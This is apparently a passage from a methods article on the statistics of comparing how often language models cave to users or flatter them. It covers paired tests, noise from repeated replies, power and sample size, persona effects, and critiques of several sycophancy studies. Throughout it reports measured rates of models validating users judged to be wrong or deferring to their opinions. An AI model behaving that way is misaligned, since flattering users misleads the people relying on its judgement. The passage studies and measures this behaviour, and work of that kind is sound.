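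When rates are near zero, the tests can lead to different conclusions. If model A caves on 4 of 100 items and model B on none, the normal test gives p = 0.046, the exact test gives 0.125, and the mid-p test gives 0.06.

In the 50-item case, all three p-values are above 0.05. An interval shows the uncertainty more directly. Arawjo simulated evaluations with 15 to 100 items and recommends the Bonett-Price interval for a paired gap in yes/no scores. This method adds two imaginary items, one disagreement in each direction, then applies the normal formula. For these 50 items, the interval runs from about −2 to 25 points, so B could be slightly worse than A or much better.

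The exact test also limits what a small benchmark can show. If all the disagreements go the same way, five give p = 0.06 and six give p = 0.03. The smallest gap that can be significant is therefore 6/n, where n is the number of items (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026, *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*). With 50 items, that is 12 points. Our gap was 12 points, but it was not significant because the disagreements split 9–3 rather than 6–0.

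Srinivasan and Menzies applied this to seven benchmarks for AI agents. One of them, AssistantBench, had 33 usable tasks, so the smallest gap that could be significant was 18.2 points. The best and worst of its 32 runs were only 15.2 points apart, so no pair could have differed significantly. For a 3-point gap to be significant, the exact test needs at least 200 items, and more if each model caves on some items where the other doesn't.

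The word "exact" refers only to the arithmetic, and the test still needs independent items.

### Bayesian models of a comparison

A Bayesian analysis can also give the probability that A caves more often than B. In the 50-item case, we can start by treating every value of A's long-run share of the disagreements as equally plausible. After a 9–3 split, the updated distribution is Beta(10, 4), which gives a probability of about 95% that A's share is above one half.

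A 95% probability that A is worse sounds much stronger than p = 0.15, though both come from the same 12 disagreements. Part of the difference is that the p-value includes lopsided results in both directions. The 95% also depends on a prior in which a near-tie is no more likely than a large difference. Someone who expects two similar models to behave alike should be less than 95% sure that A is worse.

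If each item has several replies, the model also has to allow for clustering. Bowyer and colleagues do this for one model's score with a beta-binomial model. Each item has its own rate of caving, and these rates follow a beta distribution around the overall rate θ. The number of caves Yₜ among the Nₜ replies to item t then follows

Yₜ ~ BetaBinomial(Nₜ, dθ, d(1 − θ))

The parameter d controls how much the caving rate varies between items. If d is small, the model caves nearly every time on some items and almost never on others. If d is large, all items have similar rates and the replies are close to independent.

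To fit the statistical model, a computer draws 10,000 pairs of θ and d from the prior and calculates how probable the observed counts are under each pair. It then redraws from those pairs in proportion to these probabilities, and the middle 95% of the resulting θ values is the interval. In the paper's clustered simulations, this was the only method with the right coverage at every sample size. Even intervals based on the clustered standard error had too low coverage when there was little data. The statistical model assumes that replies to the same item are interchangeable, which would not be true if one persona made the language model give in much more than another.

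For two models answering the same questions, Bowyer and colleagues use a different Bayesian model that estimates how strongly the answers are correlated. Arawjo found that it controlled false positives less well than the Bonett-Price interval and performed worse above about 125 items. A likely cause is the fitting method, which uses 10,000 draws from the prior. As data accumulate, fewer of those draws land near the correct values, so the interval is based on only a handful of them.

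### Why bootstrapping doesn't help

Bootstrapping may seem to avoid the normal approximation, since it needs no formula for the standard error. In the 50-item case, each redraw would keep both models' results for an item together, and the interval would span the middle 95% of the redrawn gaps.

The bootstrap assumes that the observed items represent all the items the benchmark could have included. A sample of 50 items may contain no example of a mistake that a model often gives in to, and redrawing from those items can't add one. If all 100 replies are clean, every redraw is clean too, so the bootstrap interval also runs from 0 to 0. More redraws don't solve this. Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 and still got intervals that were too narrow in small samples.

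Arawjo tested several kinds of bootstrap on paired yes/no scores, and none reached 95% coverage even with 100 items. He strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. Miller rarely uses the bootstrap because he considers the normal formula sufficient when there are many questions.

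## How many items and repeated answers does a small gap require?

To estimate the gap between two models more precisely, an analyst can add items or draw more replies to each item. Extra replies take less work because nobody has to write new items, but they reduce only part of the noise.

### What repeated answers can and can't fix

Suppose a model has a long-run caving rate xᵢ on item i, meaning the share of replies in which it would give way if we kept asking forever. A single reply scores 1 with probability xᵢ and 0 otherwise. The law of total variance splits the variance of these scores into two parts:

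Var(s) = Var(x) + E[σᵢ²]

Var(x) is the data noise, the variance of the caving rate xᵢ across items. E[σᵢ²] is the prediction noise, the variance of single replies around their item's caving rate, averaged over all items. For yes/no scores, σᵢ² = xᵢ(1 − xᵢ), which is zero if the model always or never caves on the item and largest if it caves half the time.

If we draw K replies per item and average them, the variance of an item's score becomes

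Var(x) + E[σᵢ²]/K

The variance of the benchmark average is the variance of the item scores, each averaged over its replies, divided by the number of items. More items therefore reduce both the noise from the choice of items and the prediction noise, which is the variation between a model's replies to the same item. More replies per item reduce only the prediction noise.

Miller works through a case in which the rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance of an even spread is 1/12. The average of x(1 − x) is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, so a single draw has a total variance of 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4. With K draws, the variance is

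1/12 + 1/(6K) = (1/12)(1 + 2/K)

Dividing the variance with K draws by the single-draw variance of 1/4 gives the share that remains, (1 + 2/K)/3. Two draws leave 67%, four leave 50% and ten leave 40%, and the share stays above a third however many draws are added.

Repetition helps more with a paired gap because pairing has already removed some of the data noise. If the two models' rates in this example have a correlation of 0.5, K draws leave (1 + 4/K)/5 of the single-draw variance, so ten draws leave 28%.

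In the fictional comparison, the item-level gaps had a standard deviation of 22 points. The spread of the single cells implies a standard deviation of about 14 points between items and 17 within items, whose squares add up to the square of the total. The within-item variation includes both prediction noise and the personas' different effects on different items, and we can't separate them with one reply per cell. Five replies per cell would cut the standard error of the gap from 1.27 points to 0.93 if this variation is all prediction noise, but would leave it at 1.27 if it is all due to personas.

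Sycophancy data contain a lot of prediction noise. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, sent four chatbots 1,000 Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. They sent each post three times through the public chat interface, and a judge marked whether each reply validated the user, softened its criticism or accepted the user's framing. The three replies got the same mark in 75.8% of cases.

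We can turn this agreement rate into a variance. If a reply gets a positive mark with probability x, three marks agree with probability 1 − 3x(1 − x). The variance of one mark is x(1 − x), so the average prediction variance is (1 − 0.758)/3, or about 0.08. The total variance of a yes/no score is at most 0.25, so prediction noise made up at least about a third of the total.

With 1,000 posts, a variance of 0.08 means repeating the run would typically move a rate by 0.9 points. Klem and Peters saw changes of about this size when they compared each chatbot with the version developers access. DeepSeek's gap on accepting the user's framing was −0.1 points in the first repetition, then +1.8 and +1.7 in the next two.

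### Why not lower the temperature?

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature, even though a model that always gives the same answer has no prediction noise.

Suppose the rates are evenly spread and each answer is a single true-or-false word. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so every rate above one half becomes 1 and every rate below it becomes 0. This raises the data noise from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance of a single draw before the change. Temperature zero therefore doesn't reduce the total variance, and averaging repeated answers can no longer reduce it.

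Lowering the temperature can also change the score itself. If the rates are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the average is 2/3. At temperature zero, the average rises to 3/4, because three quarters of the items have rates above one half. A model that caves in 40% of replies to every item could appear never to cave at temperature zero.

Wang found the same shift between the two kinds of noise on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, but the total was about the same.

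Some prediction noise also remains at temperature zero. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning strategies, such as sampling several answers and taking a vote, and ran each set-up 30 times. For the three strategies they tested at different temperatures, scores varied between runs about as much at zero as at 0.7. Single replies may vary less, because these strategies often call a model many times and some make random choices of their own.

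When an answer is one token (a word or part of a word), Miller recommends scoring the probability the model assigns to it. This removes the prediction noise without changing the model's behaviour. It doesn't work when the model reasons before answering, and it is of little use for sycophancy tests that score whole replies.

### How large are the two kinds of noise?

Wang's study (December 2025, later revised) measures both kinds of noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models, using millions of results on individual questions. For the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500, it uses about 1,000 answers per problem from each model, but the leaderboard data for the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified contain only one. The plots leave out pairs whose scores are more than five standard errors apart, because it is clear which of those models is better.

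The study's main rule of thumb is that the paired standard error of a gap is close to the standard error of one model's own score:

SE(A − B) ≈ SE(A)

The rule assumes one answer per item. An unpaired standard error would be √2 times as large, so the rule in effect assumes that pairing halves the variance. Readers can use it when a developer publishes only averages. If two models caved on 24% and 21% of 300 items, with one answer per item, the standard error would be about 2.5 points, and the 3-point gap would be weak evidence.

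Wang explains the rule with a simple model in which A and B have the same success rate on each item. The rates follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, where p is the models' average score, so most are near 0 or 1. Half of each model's variance is then data noise and half is prediction noise. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the data noise but adds the two models' prediction noise, so the difference has the same variance as one model's score.

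The rule fails on some multiple-choice tests when models score near chance. It also doesn't fit the fictional comparison, because pairing removed only about 14% of the variance there, and sycophancy benchmarks might well be similar. All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, and the study doesn't correct for clustering, so I would use the rule only as a first check.

The study's other main finding is that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise in paired comparisons. On MATH500, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half the standard error from prediction noise. On SWE-bench Verified, it was about a sixth of the standard error from prediction noise for two versions of a model trained from the same starting point. The gap between those versions had a z-score of 1.7 with one prediction per question. Averaging over five successive training checkpoints raised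 the z-score to 3.5.

Wang illustrates the possible gains with HumanEval, a coding test of 164 questions, for models that get about half of them right. The last column gives the corresponding true gap that a test would detect 80% of the time. All numbers are in percentage points.

| Analysis | Standard error of the gap | Smallest significant gap | True gap detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
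| Unpaired, one answer | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| Paired, one answer | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 | 2–4 | 3–6 |

The middle figures, which Wang calls detectable differences, are 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were that large, about half of experiments would measure a smaller gap and fail to detect a difference.

### The limits of averaging

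Averaging enough replies to each question, like adding enough questions, can make a trivial gap statistically significant. In one of Wang's examples, model A has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, and model B has a 61% chance. With enough replies to each question, we can be sure B's average is higher.

The average may also be the wrong measure. If we take a majority vote over many answers, both of these models approach 100%. When someone can check the answers, the ranking can reverse. Suppose A solves every problem 10% of the time, while B always solves half of them and never solves the rest. B has the higher average, but with enough attempts A solves every problem and B still solves only half.

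These objections apply less to sycophancy. A user who insists on a mistake normally sees only one reply, so the average rate at which the model caves is close to what users experience.

With only a few draws per question, each question's average still contains some prediction noise, so the spread of these averages overstates the data noise, which is the noise that would remain after unlimited averaging. Subtracting the estimated prediction variance divided by K, the number of draws per question, corrects for this. In Wang's test with five draws per question on MATH500, the estimate was off by about 70% without this correction, even with 2,000 questions, because the bias doesn't shrink as questions are added.

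Calculating the variance within each question and averaging over questions gives a far more stable estimate of prediction noise than running the whole benchmark five times and taking the standard deviation of the five scores. In a small simulation with 100 questions, the variance of the estimate from whole-benchmark scores was about 500 times that of the within-question estimate. The standard deviation of the five scores also leaves out data noise entirely.

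### Why one error bar per model isn't enough

Leaderboards usually give each model one error bar. Wang argues that these bars can't describe the uncertainty in every comparison, because the noise in the gap between two models' scores depends on which two are compared.

Suppose models A1 and A2 are near-copies that succeed and fail on almost the same items, and B1 and B2 are another such pair. The standard error of a gap is 1 point within each pair and 3 points between any A and any B. Error bars short enough for comparisons within a pair are far too short for comparisons between pairs, and lengthening them hides real differences between the near-copies.

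Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of replies, combines each model's results against many opponents into one rating. CRUXEval compares every model with a fixed reference model. Both methods produce a ranking but lose information specific to a pair of models.

The rule of thumb suggests that one noise level per benchmark is often good enough when models have similar scores and give one answer per item. Wang recommends that leaderboard builders check this by plotting the noise for all pairs of models, and release the results for each question so others can check it too.

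### Calculating the number of items

To plan a comparison, we choose the smallest gap worth detecting, δ, and the chance of detecting it, usually 80%. For a two-sided 5% test, the estimated gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap is another 0.84 standard errors beyond that line, 80% of estimates will cross it. The true gap must therefore be 2.80 standard errors. Miller writes the required number of items as

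n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²(A)/K(A) + σ²(B)/K(B)) / δ²

Here ω² is the data variance of the paired gap, σ²(A) and σ²(B) are the models' prediction variances, and K(A) and K(B) are the numbers of draws per item. Solving for δ gives the minimum detectable effect of a benchmark whose size is fixed:

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √((ω² + σ²(A)/K(A) + σ²(B)/K(B)) / n)

Because δ is squared in the first formula, detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many items.

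Miller uses ω² = 1/9 and no prediction noise, and finds that a 3-point gap requires 969 items. The advice that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions is based on this figure. The value of 1/9 comes from the arithmetic error in the paper's example of pairing. With the correct value of 1/12, the gap requires 727 items.

Omitting prediction noise matters much more. If each model gives one yes/no answer per item and has a prediction variance of 1/6, the number of items needed rises to more than 3,600 with either value of ω². A benchmark with 1,000 questions and one answer per question may therefore be far too small to detect a 3-point gap reliably.

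Miller's second example includes this prediction noise and uses a benchmark of 198 items. Going from one draw per item to ten reduces the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5. With the corrected value, it falls from 12.9 to 6.8, and even unlimited draws couldn't bring it below 5.7. So 198 items of this kind are too few to reliably detect a 3-point gap.

The fictional comparison has a minimum detectable effect of 2.80 × 1.27, or 3.6 points. Reliably detecting a 3-point gap would take about 420 items with the same ten personas, and detecting a 1-point gap would take about 3,800.

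Planners need these variances before they have the data. They can estimate them from a pilot or from earlier models, or simulate the whole experiment, as Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) do in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. A simulation assumes a true gap and a rate of disagreement, generates thousands of artificial benchmarks, runs the intended test on each and counts how often the test detects the gap.

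Card and colleagues advise against calculating power afterwards from the observed gap, because that calculation only restates the p-value. A result with p = 0.05 always has an "observed power" of about 50%. They also warn against adding items until the gap becomes significant, since an analyst who keeps adding items can always reach significance.

### More items or more answers?

If new items cost nothing and we can afford a fixed number of replies, we should ask each item once. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* gives a short proof for a related measure of model behaviour. For T replies spread over items with M replies each, the variance has the form

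(M × between-item variance + within-item variance) / T

*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) concludes that M = 1 is best, since only the first term depends on M. In the fictional comparison, 3,000 different items with one persona each would have given a standard error of 1.00 instead of 1.27. But we would learn less about how each item's result varies with the persona.

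Messing reaches a similar conclusion for the MMLU knowledge test. Under a plan based on the measured variances, calls go to new items first and to other prompt wordings once the items run out, which roughly halves the error.

Items are rarely free, though. Someone has to write and check them, while another reply may cost a fraction of a cent. If an item costs c times as much as one more reply from each model, the cheapest design for a given precision uses

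K = √(c × (σ²(A) + σ²(B)) / ω²)

If ω² is 1/12 and each model's prediction variance is 1/6, the two prediction variances add up to 1/3, which is four times ω². If an item also costs as much as 25 pairs of replies, with one reply from each model in a pair, ten draws per item from each model is best.

Items need not all get the same number of draws. *Position* (2025) proposes a short first round for all items, then a second round with more draws for items whose answers vary more. This avoids repeated draws on items the model always answers the same way. But the first round can't be too short. If a model gives in to the user in 10% of replies to an item, three draws will all agree 73% of the time, and the item's answers will wrongly appear consistent.

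### Why significant gaps are often too large

A test with low power misses most real gaps of the size it is meant to detect, and it exaggerates the ones it finds. Card and colleagues give an example with 500 items, a true gap of 2 points, and models that differ on 10% of items. The standard error is about 1.4 points, so a significant gap in the right direction must be at least 2.8 points, which is larger than the true gap. They estimate that power is 25% and that significant gaps are on average 1.9 times the true one. With 2,000 items, power rises to nearly 80% and the exaggeration falls to a factor of 1.1.

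In the fictional comparison, the standard error is 1.27 points, so the threshold is 2.5 points. The table shows what would happen for several possible true gaps.

| True gap | Chance of a significant result | Average size of a significant gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 12% | 3.1 points |
| 2 points | 35% | 3.3 points |
| 3 points | 66% | 3.7 points |
| 5 points | 98% | 5.1 points |

If the true gap were only 1 point and we looked only at significant results, we would typically see a gap of about 3 points. In about 1 in 40 of those results, the wrong model would appear more sycophantic.

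The bias comes from selection. The 3-point estimate is unbiased if A and B were the only pair tested and we would have reported any result, but it is probably too high if someone picked the pair out of many because its gap was significant.

Card and colleagues found signs of this problem in GLUE, a set of language tests widely used before today's chatbots. On MRPC, a GLUE test with 1,725 items, they estimated that a new model needed a lead of 1.62 points for 80% power. Papers claimed an average improvement of 0.63 points.

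Medicine has better data on the size of the problem. In *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020) analyzed 23,747 clinical trials and estimated a median power of 13%. At that power, significant results overstate the true effect by a factor of 2.9 on average. They propose shrinking each estimate towards zero by an amount based on the results of all the other trials.

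Their correction depends on how large the true effects in clinical trials tend to be, so we can't apply it to gaps between language models. A version for benchmarks would need a large collection of gaps and their standard errors, including gaps nobody found interesting. A simpler check for a single surprising gap is to test the same two models on new items and report the second result whatever it is.

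## How should variation across personas enter the comparison?

The standard error of 1.27 points for the gap between models A and B includes uncertainty from the choice of the 300 items but not from the choice of the ten user personas. For a claim about users in general, the choice of personas matters too, because ten is a small sample and another ten might have given a different gap.

### Whom the persona describes

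The fictional comparison uses user personas, which describe the person asking, rather than adopted personas, which describe a character the model plays. If a model playing a monk agrees with a user's opinion about money, it may be deferring to the user, or it may be portraying a monk who holds that opinion. A score under adopted personas mixes the two, so it is poor evidence about how the model treats different users.

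*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás et al., 2026) uses three user personas: one who agrees with a claim, one who disagrees and one who is undecided. It counts a model as sycophantic on a topic if the model ends up endorsing the claim with the first user and rejecting it with the second. These personas are a fixed set because the measure is defined by the contrast between them. Averaging over them would hide that contrast, since a model that always mirrors the user would seem to agree with the claim about half the time.

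At the other extreme, *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) uses 500 generated user personas and draws one at random for each question. Each persona combines traits such as age, education, employment and personality, which a language model wrote up as a short description. The personas matter only as a sample from a larger population. But the researchers sampled every trait independently and gave each level the same probability, so that population is an even mixture of all possible combinations, unlike the users of any real product.

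Most persona sets are somewhere in between. The ten personas in the fictional comparison were written to be varied rather than drawn from a list of users. Treating them as a random sample is an assumption, but we can't generalize beyond them without it.

### Why the gap needs its own persona variance

The fictional comparison has a crossed design, meaning that both models answer every item under every persona. We can then split the difference between the models in each cell into four parts:

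d(i, p) = g + a(i) + b(p) + e(i, p)

Here g is the overall gap, a(i) is how far item i's gap departs from g, and b(p) is how far persona p's gap departs from g. The residual e(i, p) contains prediction noise and anything specific to one combination of item and persona.

Only a persona's unequal effect on A and B counts towards b(p). Statisticians call such an effect a model-by-persona interaction.

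Suppose the gaps under the ten personas, in percentage points, are −6, −4, −2, 2, 2, 3, 6, 6, 10 and 13. They average 3 points and have a standard deviation of 6. Under three of the personas, A caves in less often than B.

The simplest test treats the ten gaps as the data. The standard error is 6/√10, or 1.90 points, and dividing the mean gap by it gives t = 1.58. Because we estimated the standard deviation from only ten values, we compare t with a t-distribution with 9 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of personas. The threshold for significance is 2.26 instead of 1.96, and the p-value is about 0.15.

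This test allows for new personas but keeps the same 300 items. To allow for both, we need the variance from each source:

| Source | Variance in one cell | Averaged over | Contribution to the gap's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 0.0208 | 300 items | 0.000069 |
| Personas | 0.00268 | 10 personas | 0.000268 |
| Residual | 0.2757 | 3,000 cells | 0.000092 |

Each persona's gap also contains residual noise, so the persona variance is smaller than 0.0036, the square of 6 points. Subtracting the noise variance, 0.2757/300, leaves 0.00268, which corresponds to a true spread of about 5.2 points.

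The standard error is the square root of the contributions that the claim requires:

SE(fixed personas) = √(0.000069 + 0.000092) = 1.27 points

SE(random personas) = √(0.000069 + 0.000268 + 0.000092) = 2.07 points

Personas account for less than 1% of the variance in a single cell but more than 60% of the variance of the gap when we treat them as random. This is because persona effects average out over only ten personas, while the other two sources average out over hundreds or thousands of observations. So personas can matter to the comparison even if they explain only 1% of the variance in individual results.

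With the larger standard error, the 95% interval runs from about −1.5 to 7.5 points. There is fairly good evidence that A caves in more than B under these ten personas (p = 0.02), but it doesn't support the same claim about users in general. The data do show that the gap depends on the persona. If all ten true gaps were equal, residual noise would give the observed gaps a standard deviation of about 3 points, and one as large as 6 would be very unlikely (p < 0.001).

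I would not put much weight on the exact value of 2.07, because ten personas are too few to estimate a spread well. The standard deviation is estimated at 6 points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 11 points.

### A standard deviation is not a standard error

The 6-point standard deviation measures the spread across personas, and the average becomes more certain as personas are added. A 3-point gap can therefore be distinguished from noise even though it is smaller than the standard deviation. If the standard deviation stayed at 6 points with 50 personas, the standard error on the same items would be 0.85 points, and a 3-point gap would be 3.5 standard errors from zero. With 275 personas, the gap would be more than 8 standard errors from zero.

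The mistake is worse when the standard deviation comes from one model's scores, because it then includes variation that both models share. Two models' scores could each vary by 15 points across personas while the gap between them stayed at almost exactly 3 points.

The standard deviation is still useful for estimating how often the ranking would reverse. If the gaps under different personas follow a normal distribution with a mean of 3 points and a true standard deviation of 5.2, B would cave in more than A under about 28% of personas. Testing more personas would make us surer of the average gap, but it wouldn't reduce that 28%.

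### More items or more personas?

If the personas stand for users in general, we can use the same variances to estimate the gain from collecting 15,000 replies per model instead of 3,000.

| Design | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|
| 300 items × 10 personas, one reply each | 2.07 |
| 300 items × 10 personas, five replies each | 1.89 at best |
| 1,500 items × 10 personas | 1.73 |
| 300 items × 50 personas | 1.19 |

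Adding items helps less than adding personas here because every new item is tested with the same ten personas. Even with unlimited items, the standard error would stay above 1.64 points, so the smallest gap we could reliably detect would be at least 4.6 points.

We could also make the standard error much smaller without collecting more replies, by drawing a different ten personas for each item from a pool of 500 instead of using the same ten for every item. Each persona would then appear with six items, and the standard error for new items and new users would be 1.29 points. The comparison stays paired only if both models are given the same personas with each item.

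The drawback is that we learn almost nothing about any particular persona from six items. If we want to know whether B is worse with elderly users, we need either a fully crossed design with a few personas or a pool in which many personas are elderly. Writing 500 good personas also takes work, and a model used to generate them may produce 500 versions of a few types.

Some designs can't separate the effects of personas from the effects of items. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 3,298 prompts, each written for one of 953 synthetic users, so each user has only three or four prompts on average. If the gap between two models is unusually large for one user, the cause could be the user or the prompts. The paper computed its confidence intervals by resampling prompts rather than users, which treats prompts written for the same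 user as independent. With so few prompts per user, the error is probably small. If results for the same user's prompts had a correlation of 0.1, the standard errors would be about 12% too low.

### A ranking that reverses when models play a character

Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, had 13 small open models adopt 275 personas, including an investor who strips failing factories of their assets and a monk who prays all day for the relief of suffering. Under each persona, each model answered 4,950 prompts in which a user states an opinion on a debatable subject and asks for agreement. The models also answered the prompts without a persona.

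The model was instructed to begin its reply by agreeing, disagreeing, partly agreeing, or partly disagreeing. A program searched for these keywords and scored agreement as 1, disagreement as 0, and either partial answer as 0.5. The main text refers to an appendix for a check against manual labels, but the appendix describes only the scoring rule.

These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Score without a persona | Average over 275 personas | Standard deviation across personas |
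|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.03 |

Without a persona, Mistral agrees with users 6 points more than Qwen does, but averaged over the personas, it agrees 3 points less. In the rounded scores for all 13 models, 16 of the 78 pairs change order in this way.

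The reversal between Mistral and Qwen is unlikely to be due to chance. If the 4,950 prompts were independent, the standard error of the 6-point gap would be about 1 point even without pairing. For the 3-point gap, the standard deviations of 13 and 8 points measure the spread across 275 personas, so dividing them by √275 gives standard errors of 0.8 and 0.5 points for the two averages. The standard error of the gap can't exceed their sum, 1.3 points, so the gap (3.2 points before rounding) is at least 2.5 standard errors from zero.

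The first calculation ignores the grouping of the prompts into 33 topics of 150 each, and accounting for it could make the standard error considerably larger. The second treats the prompts as fixed. Still, I think the more natural reading is that Mistral and Qwen respond differently to being given a character. The plain prompt is one condition among many, and a ranking based on it is little evidence of how the models would compare in an app where they play characters.

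The gap between the models also depends on the persona. Shah and colleagues had each model fill in a 40-item personality questionnaire for every persona, then used the answers to calculate an agreeableness score from 0 to 1. For each additional 0.1 of agreeableness, Mistral's sycophancy score rises by 3.3 points and Qwen's by 1.5. The two fitted lines cross at roughly 0.6, and above that Mistral should agree with users more than Qwen does. The models rated the personas separately, so their agreeableness scales may not match exactly.

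### What the tests on agreeableness show

The study's main claim is about this effect of agreeableness within each model. Shah and colleagues predicted that agreeable characters would give in to users more, and report support for this in 9 of the 13 models. They used a one-sided test, so the p-value is small only when agreeable characters score higher.

For GPT-OSS 20B, the difference was in the opposite direction from the one tested. Splitting the personas at the median agreeableness score gave t = −4.95 and a one-sided p-value of 1.000. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about one in a million. The result tables list the model among those that "fail to reject" the null hypothesis, alongside Qwen 3 0.6B, which agreed with everything and so couldn't show any effect.

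An appendix table gives two-sided p-values for the correlation between agreeableness and sycophancy. GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 3 1B and Yi 6B have negative correlations with p-values below 0.001. A fairer summary would be that nine models show a positive relationship, three show a negative one and one always scores the maximum.

A one-sided test is reasonable if we would treat a strong result in the wrong direction the same as no result. Here the test should be two-sided, because the paper discusses GPT-OSS's negative relationship as a finding and recommends models with absent or negative relationships for giving critical feedback. Most comparisons of two models should also use a two-sided test, because we would care about either model being worse.

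The paper also applies six tests to each model, and all nine positive results passed all six. It takes this agreement as strong confirmation, but the tests use the same 275 pairs of numbers, so they share any problem with the personas, the prompts or the keyword scoring. Two of them are the same test, because testing a correlation is mathematically identical to testing the slope of a regression with one predictor. For Qwen 3 0.6B, the one-sided p-value for the slope (0.466) is half the two-sided p-value for the correlation (0.931), after rounding. Agreement among the other tests shows that the result doesn't depend much on the shape of the distribution, but a second set of personas would be much better evidence.

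The reported effect sizes are also inconsistent. They are given as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, here across personas. The abstract gives a largest effect of d = 2.33, which the introduction attributes to SmolLM3 3B, but the result tables give 0.46 for that model, and the largest value in them is 1.28, for OLMo 3 7B.

The other results support the tables. SmolLM3's agreeable characters average 0.198 and its less agreeable ones 0.146, with a standard deviation of about 0.12. Dividing the difference of 0.052 by 0.12 gives a d of 0.43, close to the reported 0.46. A d of 2.33 would require a difference of about 0.28.

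The table comparing the two groups prints a 95% confidence interval after each difference, but the interval is for the agreeable group's average. For Mistral, the difference is 0.082 and the interval next to it runs from 0.306 to 0.350.

### Does knowing the user change which model looks better?

Commercial chatbots often have more information about a user than a one-line persona contains, because they keep past conversations or a summary of them. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from each of 38 American students. They asked five models for advice on ten situations adapted from Reddit posts by people other users had judged to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong.

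The models replied with no context, with the student's conversations, or with a memory profile summarizing those conversations. The table shows the rate of sycophantic replies without context and the estimated changes from that rate in percentage points.

| Model | No context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
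| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

Without context, Gemini 2.5 Pro has the lowest rate, 11 points below GPT 5.1. Adding its 45-point change with context puts it at about 75%, far above GPT 5.1 if that model's rate stays near 41%. These estimates are rough because the regression also lets the change vary with the student's gender, politics and, for two of the models, how well the model understood the student. GPT 5.1's change may also not be zero, even though it isn't significant. But these caveats seem unlikely to explain a reversal this large.

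Jain and colleagues clustered their standard errors on the students, which is the right choice for a claim about other students like them. They treated the ten situations as fixed, so the errors don't cover other requests for advice. Most benchmarks instead allow for new questions and treat the users as fixed. Llama 4 Scout produced gibberish with some contexts, so the researchers removed 38% of the students' conversation histories for that model. The design is therefore not fully crossed, and Scout's 25-point change comes from a different group of students than the other models' changes.

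The larger study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that the effect of a user profile varies widely between models. They measured how often 14 models agreed with a claim they should have challenged. Putting a matching one-paragraph profile just before the prompt raised this rate by 7.0 points on average, with a 95% interval from 6.5 to 7.4. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, so adding a profile can change the gap between two models by as much as 21 points. Somebody else's profile changed the average rate by only 0.3 points, with an interval that included zero, so the extra text doesn't explain the increase.

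Bhattacharjee and colleagues also compared Gemini 3.1 Pro with the average of the other 13 models, because Gemini graded the replies and might have favored its own. Gemini's rate was 3.0 points above the average with no context, 5.5 above with a matching profile, and 4.2 below with the profile and a long conversation that was mostly about science and mathematics. All three intervals include zero, and the first runs from −6.9 to +12.6. These results aren't good evidence of a reversal, or that Gemini has the same rate as any particular rival. The intervals treat the other models, which differ a lot, as a sample from a larger set, so they are much wider than an interval for the gap between two named models would be.

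The user's behavior can matter more than the user's identity. Nogueira and colleagues ran the same three personas on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese, first with a user who keeps asking for the model's opinion and then with one who only argues a side. When the user asked directly, Gemini 3.1 Pro was sycophantic on 21.1% of topics and Claude Opus 4.6 on 23.7%, a difference of one topic. When the user only argued, the rates were 86.8% for Gemini and 36.8% for Claude.

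A difference of one topic is meaningless here because each topic has only one conversation per persona in each mode. A model that endorsed or rejected claims at random with equal probability would appear sycophantic on about a quarter of topics. A difference of 19 topics, as in the debates, is much harder to attribute to chance.

The effect of a persona can also change direction with the measure and the model's role. Across nine models, Kelley and Riedl found that adding a persona made replies more emotionally validating and more hedged. Models also became less likely to accept the user's framing of the problem when giving personal advice, but more open to the user's position in debates. An average over all these measures might show almost no effect.

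### Which number to report

We can report the gap between models for every persona, for the worst persona, or as an average across personas. The choice should depend on how the result will be used, and it is best made before seeing the data.

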